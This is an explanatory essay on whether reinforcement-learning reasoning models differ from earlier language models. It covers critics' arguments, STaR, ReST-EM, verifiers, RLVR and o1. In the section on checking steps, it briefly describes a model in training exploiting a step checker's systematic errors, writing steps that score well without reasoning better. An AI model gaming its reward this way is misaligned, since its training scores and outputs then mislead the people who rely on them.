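# Are reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning a new paradigm or still language models?

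## Language models before o1 and the objections made to them

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the leading AI companies have built their best models this way since. People who study these systems disagree about whether they are a new paradigm, to which older criticisms of language models no longer apply, or the same kind of system with another round of training. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how language models worked before o1 and what critics had said about them.

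### Training, sampling and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a program runs the network over a vast body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable. In a 2024 interview excerpted in the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said this text amounts to about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The network produced by pretraining is called the base model.

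To get an answer from a language model, a program feeds it a prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities the model outputs, adds that token to the text, and runs the same model again on the longer text. Engineers call such a model autoregressive because its output becomes its input. Once a token is added, it stays in the text, though later tokens can contradict it.

Pretraining adjusts a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning adjusts it using a score, called the reward. The model tries something, the training program scores the result, and it then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind's program for old Atari video games learned to play this way. Developers had also applied reinforcement learning to language models before o1. To train chatbots, they asked people to rate answers, trained a second network to predict the ratings,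 and then adjusted the language model towards answers that the second network rated highly. That reward reflected what people liked, which is not always what is correct.

Before o1, the nearest thing to a reasoning model was an ordinary language model with a different prompt. In 2022 researchers showed that a large language model solves more multi-step problems if the prompt leads it to write the intermediate steps before the answer, either by including worked examples or by telling it to think step by step. This required no retraining, and the intermediate text became known as "chain of thought". Another method was to generate several chains of thought for one question and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. So a model's first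 answer could understate its ability, and using more computation on a question, by generating more text about it, was one way to get better answers. It remained an open question what the written steps were doing.

### LeCun: errors, effort and planning

In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called autoregressive language models "doomed". His argument fits on one line. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer *n* tokens long is then correct with probability

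P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being wrong. A 100-token answer is then correct with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, and a 500-token answer with probability 0.99^500, about 0.7%. Better training lowers the error rate *e*, but long enough answers will still usually be wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 500-token answer is correct about 61% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer is correct only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that this defect can't be fixed without a major redesign, and PPC Land reported that he was still using the word "doomed" in September 2025. If he is right, a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering should do much worse than one that answers immediately.

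The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are questionable. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error is recoverable. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview.

It matters a good deal. At 1% per token, a 500-token answer contains five bad tokens on average. Scatter them at random and almost no answer escapes. If instead they come in runs of fifty, only about one answer in ten contains a run, and the other nine are clean, at the same average error rate. Real errors do hang together. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models predict the last digit of a result more accurately after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, even though the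 last digit does not depend on the others. (The paper connects this with LeCun's argument, since one slip makes the next more likely. But an answer that already contains a slip has already failed by LeCun's standard, and further slips cannot make it fail again.)

Arbuzov and colleagues go after the uniform error rate. They point to measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they propose to count errors on these key tokens separately from errors on the rest:

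P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* · (1 − *e*_non)^(*n*−*k*)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens. If 45 tokens out of 500 are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are practically safe, the answer is correct about 64% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from assuming fewer errors overall. If all five expected errors are concentrated on those 45 tokens, the figure drops to about 0.5%. If key tokens stay a fixed share of the text, the decay is still exponential, just slower. It stops being exponential only if *k* grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but have not measured themselves.

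The remaining reply to LeCun, that a model can recover from errors, is much stronger. Miranda suggests modelling the text as moving between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of getting back. If text that is on track still has a 1% chance per token of going off, and text that is off track has a 5% chance per token of returning, the probability of being on track settles at 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05), about 83%, and stays there however long the text runs. LeCun's 0.7% is the chance that every token is right. That is the relevant probability for a puzzle in which one illegal move spoils the solution, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses his formula for such puzzles. It is the wrong one for a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts. Formal versions of LeCun's argument tend to assume that errors cannot be undone. *Limits of Reliability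 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the distance between an output and a reference text so that later tokens can never reduce it.

Language models before o1 could sometimes recover from their own mistakes. In 2023, in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can put down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant, Razied, defended LeCun with a better version of the objection. A base model has learned to continue text that people wrote. When it makes a mistake no person would make, such as announcing in a chess commentary that the queen is gone when she is still on the board, it has to continue a text unlike anything in its training, and it goes on as though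 the mistake were true. Razied attributed this to the training data, whereas LeCun had blamed autoregression. A model trained on plenty of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would stay coherent even if it were autoregressive. People avoid the problem because they learn by acting and seeing what happens, which a system that learns purely by imitation does not do.

If that is right, training can change the recovery rate. Nobody in this exchange had measured it. Miranda describes a test of whether the recovery model or LeCun's formula better fits real success rates at different lengths, but reports no results.

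LeCun objected that a language model makes one pass through the network for each token, whether the question is trivial or has no answer at all, whereas a person spends longer on a harder problem. He took this as a sign that the reasoning in such models is very primitive. But as he acknowledged, the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model that writes more before it answers also computes more. Chain-of-thought prompting already exploited this, and theorists have proved that the extra text widens the range of problems a network can solve. In early 2024, there was still no model that wrote at length when a problem required it and used the extra text well.

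He also held that language models cannot plan. The system he wanted would first produce a candidate answer in some abstract form, score it with a separate function, and optimise it to improve the score before putting the result into words. He predicted in the interview that many systems would be able to plan their answers within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. His slides advised abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model of the world, and using reinforcement learning only when the plan fails, because he thought it needed far too many trials.

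### Kambhampati and Chollet: retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He argued that a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model does this by combining pieces of its training text, which accounts for both its apparent creativity and its false statements. Reasoning in the strict sense often requires searching through many possibilities, and Kambhampati found nothing in how these models are trained or used to suggest that they do this.

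Kambhampati supported this with an experiment in Blocks World, a standard test for planning programs in which the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a required pattern. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, produced correct plans for 30% of the problems. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4's performance fell sharply. Conventional planning programs could still solve the problems because they don't use the meanings of the names. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's successes relied on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 did no planning in the familiar cases, since people can also struggle with a puzzle they know when it is reworded with nonsense words.

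Kambhampati also allowed that training a model on planning problems and their solutions might raise its score, but he said this would only convert planning into retrieval from memory. Taken strictly, this objection is hard to refute, because any improvement from training counts as more retrieval. When his laboratory had models criticise their own plans, the results got worse, because the models passed bad plans and rejected good ones. That finding is evidence against Gwern's optimism about self-correction, at least for the models of 2023. Kambhampati recommended using the language model to supply guesses and a separate program, whose verdicts are guaranteed to be correct, to check them.

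He was dismissive of chain-of-thought prompting. His 2023 column in Communications of the ACM compared it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. The column used the name for repeated coaching, in which a person who knows the answer keeps prompting until the model gives it, but the 2022 experiments involved no coaching. The 2024 version of the article keeps the criticism of coaching but no longer uses the name Clever Hans.

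François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave a richer account of what a language model stores in his October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. He began with an older finding about networks that represent each word as a point in space. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", so a fixed step in the space works like a tiny program that turns male nouns into female ones. He suggested that a large language model holds millions of such programs, most of them far more complicated, and that a prompt retrieves one. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. Because the space is continuous, a prompt can also land between stored programs, so the model can produce more than was put into it.

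Chollet thinks a model of this sort cannot write a new program when no stored one fits. He discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Recognising a type of problem, recalling the template and filling in new values may be called reasoning, but Chollet reserved the word intelligence for composing a new procedure on the spot from pieces of old ones. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. A system that had the general procedure would be able to handle any shift.

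Patel objected that children drill algebra for years and nobody says they have merely memorised it. He asked why, if a model has seen nearly everything, it should matter what it would do with something it has not seen. Chollet granted that people mix recall with reasoning all the time, but replied that the world keeps changing, so no amount of training covers what comes next. Unlike some critics, he said what would change his mind: a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are new relative to its training data. He had built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test for this, and he thought that a language model that reached 80% on it without training aimed at the test would quite possibly be on the way to general intelligence.

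### Marcus and Bender: what the data can teach

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had been making a related complaint since the 1990s. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes experiments in which he trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received. All the training examples were even numbers. The networks returned many new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, and adding more layers did not help. Given 15, for instance, a network answered 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. Marcus called the region around the training examples the "training space" and argued that networks of this kind fill in gaps within it but do not generalise beyond it.

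Marcus did not think reinforcement learning would solve these problems either. People had admired DeepMind's Atari program for discovering that digging a tunnel through the wall wins the game Breakout. Marcus cited an experiment in which researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor of that program with the paddle at a slightly different height, and it failed. Rewarding it for winning had taught it only what to do in the exact situations it had practised.

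In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus extended the argument to language models. He proposed combining neural networks with symbols and explicit rules, because a rule of algebra applies to any number, even one unlike those seen before. It is less clear how far the even-number experiment applies to large language models. Its networks had three layers and were trained on a handful of examples, whereas a large model's training text covers so much that it is often impossible to tell which questions fall outside it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that successful networks use only a small part of their capacity for memorising and owe many of their achievements to generalisation, but that the regularities they find often stop holding a short way beyond the data.

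*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the best-known phrase in the debate, argues that a language model stitches together word sequences according to how such sequences combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender is a linguist, and the claim rests on an account of how language works rather than on an experiment. On this account, people in conversation build up a shared picture of the world and attach words to it, while a network trained only on text gets the words and nothing for them to refer to. High test scores do not settle the matter on this view, because models have passed tests of language understanding by picking up accidental regularities in the questions.

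### Four things a new paradigm could change

These critics raised different objections to the same systems. Some objections are about the network's architecture or its training signal, meaning what training pushes the network towards. Others are about how the system uses computation while it answers, or about the abilities that people had observed in it.

| Objection | What it depends on | What would count against it |
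|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors compound | Use of computation (text grows one token at a time, without repair); on Razied's version, the training signal | Models that regularly find and fix their own mistakes in long texts |
| LeCun: fixed computation per token | Architecture for a single token; use of computation for a whole answer | Models that write more on harder problems and get more of them right |
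| LeCun: no planning | Architecture and use of computation | Planning by a model that still produces one token after another |
| Kambhampati: approximate retrieval | Training signal; observed abilities | Sound plans for problems with disguised names |
| Chollet: stored programs | Use of computation (a frozen network that only fetches); observed abilities | Success on tasks unlike anything in the training data |
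| Marcus: the training space | Architecture and the way networks learn from examples; observed abilities | Reliable extension of a rule to cases outside the examples |
| Bender and colleagues: stochastic parrots | Training signal (text alone) | A signal that ties the text to something besides more text |

"New paradigm" can mean a change in a model's architecture, its training signal, how much it writes before answering, or its observed abilities, and the answer may differ for each. A company can replace the training signal while keeping the architecture, or let a model write a hundred times as much before answering without retraining it. Observed abilities can jump for either reason, or because the model is larger and its data better.

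Three months before o1 appeared, Patel described to Chollet the view of people who expected most progress to come from larger models. They thought that some reinforcement learning, or more computation at the time of answering, would be a fairly straightforward addition to what they already had. Chollet replied, "It is everything." Someone who identifies a system with its network and what the network learned in pretraining would see such an addition as a small change. Chollet saw it as the essential one because he identified intelligence with what a system does when it meets a new problem.

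## How models came to be trained on their own correct answers, 2017 to 2024

The addition that Patel and Chollet argued about in June 2024 already existed. Researchers had been training networks on the networks' own successful attempts for years, first at board games, then at formal proofs, and from 2022 at reasoning written in ordinary English. The versions differ mainly in how they find the successful attempts and how much searching that takes.

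### Board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a program trained to play Hex, in which two players place stones on a grid and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. The program's neural network, the "apprentice", proposed a move immediately. Its tree search, the "expert", was much slower because it looked ahead, playing out thousands of simulated games from the current position before choosing the move it had explored most.

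In each round of training, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the search chose a move for each position, and a new apprentice learned to predict those moves. The search then used the new apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to explore first, which made the search stronger and gave the next apprentice better moves to learn from. Anthony and his colleagues called this expert iteration.

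A network that had only learned to copy a plain search won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the researchers put such a network inside the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search, even though it ran at half the speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The researchers also tried REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning in which a network plays games and the training program makes the moves from won games more likely. It learned more slowly than expert iteration and reached a lower level. The recipe DeepSeek published for a reasoning model in 2025 is nonetheless closer to REINFORCE.

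DeepMind developed the same loop independently, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to three games with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with a random network and the rules of the game. For each position, the network outputs a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search guided by these numbers returns better move probabilities, π, and the game eventually produces an actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

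(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first term pulls the estimate towards the real result. The second is the loss that a language model minimises in pretraining, except that the search's preferred moves take the place of the next token in a human text.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. So a network can learn moves by imitation and still surpass every player it started from, as long as something keeps supplying better examples than the network would produce by itself. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero in an older family of methods, approximate policy iteration, for this reason. In chess, the better examples came from a search that could simulate any move exactly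 and determine who had won, but no such simulator exists for an argument in English.

### Formal proofs

Proofs in a formal language are closer to a game, because a program can check every step. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI used one such language, Metamath, for GPT-f, which combined a language model with explicit search (*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, 2020). The model read a statement to prove and wrote a possible proof step as text. A valid step either proves the statement or replaces it with new ones to prove, so a separate program kept a tree of the statements still to be proved. The program picked one of these, sampled 32 steps from the model and discarded the invalid ones, and it repeated this up to 128 times.

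In each round, Polu and Sutskever ran this search on the training theorems, added the new proofs to the training data and trained the model again. Two rounds barely helped a model with about 700 million parameters, raising the share of held-out theorems it proved from 42.6% to 43.2%. A smaller model gained more from training on successes alone, rising from 34.8% to 38.3%. The larger model reached 47.2% when they also trained it to predict whether a statement would end up proved, and used that prediction to steer the search. Unlike the added proofs, the data for this prediction task included statements the search had failed to prove.

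Two years later, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested whether retraining was better than searching more. The team generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty in Lean, another proof language, and supplied proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy ones. One loop retrained the model after each round of searching, while the other kept searching with the original model. Of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, the retrained models proved six and the original model proved none.

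Six out of 800 isn't many, and each loop searched only once per inequality in each round, so a much longer search might have found some of these proofs too. The training data is more interesting, because nobody had written proofs of these inequalities for the model to copy. The model learned from its own proofs of the easier ones and then proved some harder ones.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

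Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, dropped both the tree search and the formal language. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a language model, a set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the worked examples and a new question in the prompt, and let the model write a rationale (a short chain of thought) and an answer.
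2. Compare the answer with the known one. If they match, keep the rationale. Nobody checks whether it makes sense.
3. If they don't match, ask again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the model now writes a rationale that ends in the correct answer, keep that, but delete the hint, as though the model had managed without it.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on everything kept.
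5. Use the fine-tuned model to attempt the questions again, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

Here is one round on four invented problems. The first is to find the cost of 12 pens at three for £2. The model writes that 12 pens make four groups of three, and four times £2 is £8. The answer is correct, so the rationale stays. The second is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. The model crosses out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and gets 1/4. This answer is also correct, so the rationale stays, although the method is nonsense and would turn 12/24, which equals 1/2, into 1/4.

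The third asks how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 11:15. The model subtracts 9 from 11 and 15 from 40, and answers two hours and 25 minutes, or 145. Given 95 as a hint, it counts 20 minutes to 10:00 and 75 more to 11:15, and the new rationale goes into the training set without the hint. The last asks for the average speed of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. The model answers 45, and its rationale still ends in 45 when it is given the correct answer, 40, as a hint, so this problem contributes nothing to the round. Fine-tuning then uses three rationales: a good one, a bad one, and one that the model could write only with the answer as a hint.

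Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and on the GSM8K word problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None; worked examples without reasoning in the prompt | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| None; worked examples with reasoning in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
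| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model trained this way nearly matched a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size, which had trained on the answers alone and scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, it scored almost twice as high as it did when trained on answers alone, but still got nearly nine in ten problems wrong.

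For sums of two numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained to give the answer directly. The researchers then added longer sums to the training, which became less stable. The model solved many, but not all, of the nine- and ten-digit sums it was tested on, though it had never trained on sums of that length. Marcus's networks had failed at this sort of extension. GPT-J probably did better because the written steps reduce a long sum to the same small operation on one column after another.

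The filter is weak on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses is right one time in five. Some of the rationales that passed just restated the question and gave the answer. Still, when crowdworkers compared rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to prefer the later ones. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as a method that improves accuracy but often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right less closely.

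### Why this is reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary training on filtered text. It also approximates reinforcement learning, as can be shown in a few lines.

Let *y* be everything the model writes in reply to a question, and *p*(*y*) the probability that it writes exactly that. Let the reward *r*(*y*) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then just the probability of a correct answer:

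*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*)

Reinforcement learning changes the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises *J* fastest. This direction is the gradient, ∇*J*. The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the model, so only *p* changes:

∇*J* = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*)

From calculus, ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, so ∇*p* can be replaced by *p* ∇log *p*:

∇*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)

This is now an average over texts that the model itself would write, so a program can estimate it by sampling *N* of them:

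∇*J* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*y*ᵢ) ∇log *p*(*y*ᵢ)

Wrong answers have *r* = 0, so they add nothing to the gradient. The gradient is therefore the sum of ∇log *p* over the correct samples, the same as in fine-tuning on them. Since log *p* of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the calculation for each token is the same as in pretraining.

STaR does not fit the formula exactly. The formula requires random samples from the current model, whereas STaR takes only the most likely answer to each question and then makes many updates with the same batch. STaR also trains on rationales written with a hint, which the model produced from a different prompt. In the invented round, the formula therefore covers the pens and fraction problems but not the time problem, which the model solved only with a hint.

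This derivation is probably the best argument that reasoning models are still language models. The network and the calculation are the same as in pretraining, but the model, rather than people, now writes the training text, which is kept only if its answer matches the answer key.

This may be a bigger change than it sounds, because the filter checks only the final answer. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem, corrects it, and reaches the right answer, the filter keeps the whole text, and training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The loop can therefore supply the examples Razied wanted, of a model's own mistakes followed by corrections, provided that the model sometimes recovers by chance and can write enough text to do so. STaR's rationales were a few sentences long, which left little room for this. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes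 STaR as sampling plus verification, and proposes using the same idea to teach a model whole strategies of reasoning as well as individual steps.

### More samples, fresh samples and wrong answers

At Google DeepMind, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop on much larger models from the PaLM 2 family, using competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset) and programming tasks (APPS). They called their version ReST-EM. It takes 32 random samples per mathematics problem, keeps up to ten correct ones, uses no hints, and fine-tunes the original model each time. The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, an old statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first forms an improved distribution over texts,

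*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) / P(correct)

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. The second trains the model to match *q*. If the match were perfect, one round would make the model solve every training problem that it had ever solved, every time. It would learn nothing directly from the problems it had never solved. To get anywhere with those, it has to generalise from the others.

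Accuracy on new MATH problems rose modestly, by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest. The largest reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On the programming tasks, a second round made the results worse, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems. Training on one correct solution per problem written by the model worked better than training on one human-written solution to each of the same problems. They suggested that this was because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. Training also raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, at every *k* they tried, though the gain was usually largest at *k* = 1.

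ReST-EM collects a large batch of samples before it trains the model. Standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling during training, so that each update uses text from the latest version of the model. Singh and colleagues avoided this because constant sampling takes a great deal of computation when a model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Both STaR and ReST-EM also throw away the failures. It seems obvious that a model should learn from wrong answers too, but the mathematics is a little surprising here. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ∇log *p* over the model's own samples is zero. One can therefore subtract any constant *b* from the reward without changing the average update:

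∇*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) (*r*(*y*) − *b*) ∇log *p*(*y*)

If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time and *b* is 0.25, a correct answer has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one has a weight of −0.25, so training actively pushes the wrong answers down. With unlimited samples, subtracting *b* would make no difference, because raising the probability of correct answers already lowers that of the others. With only a few samples, it makes the estimate much less noisy. Correct answers get very little weight on problems the model nearly always solves and much more on problems it rarely solves.

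Negative weights can also damage the model if a program reuses the same samples for many updates, because it can keep lowering the probability of a bad text indefinitely. OpenAI researchers introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017, and it became a standard method for training chatbots. It addresses this problem by removing the benefit of moving any one token's probability too far over repeated updates. GRPO, the PPO variant that DeepSeek later used, sets *b* to the average reward of several answers to the same question.

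### Checking answers or checking steps

Other researchers in this period trained separate networks to recognise correct answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems for this purpose. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second network, the verifier, chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. This worked significantly better than the language model alone, and it improved more with additional training data than fine-tuning did. The method is a simple form of explicit search that happens when the model answers a question, whereas STaR selects solutions during training.

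Like STaR, a verifier trained only on final answers would learn to accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The alternative is to judge each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares the two and finds that scoring final answers takes fewer labels to get those answers right, but that scoring the steps, or approximating such scores, helps get the reasoning right. Its rule of thumb is to score outcomes when they can be checked reliably and completely, and steps otherwise.

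In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions as correct or not, and trained a verifier to predict the marks. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. Later projects tried to avoid the human labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues from a given step many times and the step is rated by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. These ratings again depend on final answers.

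Step checkers were less reliable on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they typically fail to generalise beyond problems like those in GSM8K and MATH. Using a checker to supply the training reward, rather than just to pick among finished answers, creates a worse problem. The checker is a network with systematic errors, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them by writing steps that score well without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on step checkers as the main reward. An answer key is a cruder check, but it rejects a wrong final answer however the steps are written.

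### The method gets a name

In November 2024, two months after o1 came out, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models. In the last stage of training, the institute used PPO, as chatbot developers had done for years, but replaced the network that predicts human ratings with a program that checks the answer. This worked for mathematics problems with known answers and for instructions that a program can test, such as a length limit. The institute called this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, and the name became common.

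*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits RLVR with removing the opacity of learned scorers and the opportunities to game them, at least for final answers. That's a bit generous, because a mechanical check is exact only about what it checks. It still passes a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, or a program that fails on every case the tests leave out.

This history makes it hard to argue that reasoning models began with a new training principle in September 2024. STaR already used a reward of 1 or 0, and the loop of attempting, selecting and retraining goes back at least to 2017. The resulting models may still differ from earlier language models in their abilities or limits. For example, Anthony and colleagues' Hex player beat a strong Hex program on a small board, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, used essentially the same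 algorithm and became better at Go than any human. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex player.

The history also somewhat weakens Kambhampati's description of these models as retrieving from their training text. Polu's model and its search had found most of the proofs that the model trained on. Kambhampati could still say that the model retrieved its proofs of hard inequalities from those training proofs, but "retrieval" would then have to include reusing what the model and its search had found.

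### Why did it take until 2024?

After o1 was released, people outside the large companies wondered why nobody had released a similar model in 2022 or 2023. Chain-of-thought prompting was well known, STaR had been public since March 2022, and companies were already training chatbots by reinforcement learning.

Part of the answer is that the base models weren't good enough. The loop learns only from successes, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop couldn't get started with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, even on simple sums. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, 32 independent attempts have a 3% chance of producing at least one success. If it solves the problem 3% of the time, the chance is 62%. Pretraining on web text and mathematics also raised the share of held-out theorems that GPT-f proved from 31.6% to 42.6%. But weak base models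 don't explain the small gains in 2023. PaLM 2 was good enough for the loop to work, and it still gained only about six points on MATH.

Context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, may also have mattered. GPT-f worked with 2,048 tokens, which left little room to try an approach, abandon it and start again. By the end of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models that accepted more than 100,000 tokens, so the limit was no longer the obstacle, though the compute needed to generate long texts during training could still be one.

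Zelikman and colleagues noted that ten samples took about ten times as long as one, and they had to cap training on GSM8K. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and makes 16 attempts at each question would produce 1,600 times as much text as a single attempt of 100 tokens. Polu and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100, then a leading AI chip, for a full run with a fairly small model. Even so, large companies could have afforded more computing than anyone publicly reported using. Singh and colleagues said their method took little computing compared with pretraining.

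The method was harder to implement than to describe. Zelikman and colleagues reported that sampling more randomly made their models worse and that hints made them better. Singh and colleagues, working with different models and tasks, used random sampling successfully and dropped hints because hints led to more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Polu and Sutskever found that too much training on the same theorems "dramatically hurts" later rounds, apparently because the model becomes overconfident and stops exploring. A company that tried the method in 2023 and saw a small gain followed by a plateau couldn't easily tell whether the method was limited or the implementation was bad.

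This last explanation, together with the cost of trying a much larger run, seems the most convincing for the period after 2022. No published result before o1 suggested that such a run would add much more than a few points, and learned checkers looked at least as promising. A cleaner test would be to train a 2022 base model with the methods and computing budget of 2025. If it improved about as much as newer models do, the base models were not what held the method back.

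The delay may also have been shorter than it looks, because the work behind o1 began before OpenAI released it. Jerry Tworek and Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, later worked on o1.

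## OpenAI's o1 and the question of hidden search, late 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported impressive test results but few details of the method. For the next few months, people outside the company argued about whether o1 wrote one long text or whether a hidden program searched through many texts and picked the best.

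The answer matters because LeCun, Kambhampati and Chollet had argued that language models lacked something like search or planning. If OpenAI had attached a search program to a language model, these critics could say it had built the different kind of system they had asked for. If o1 was one model writing one text, then an autoregressive network was doing things they had thought it couldn't do.

### What OpenAI disclosed

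OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per question. One shows accuracy rising with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with test-time compute, the computation spent on answering. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each doubling adds about the same number of points. Each further point therefore takes more computation than the last. The training graph was probably the bigger surprise, since Singh and colleagues had seen their gains level off after two or three rounds.

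The announcement also gave AIME scores for three ways of using the model:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote among 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
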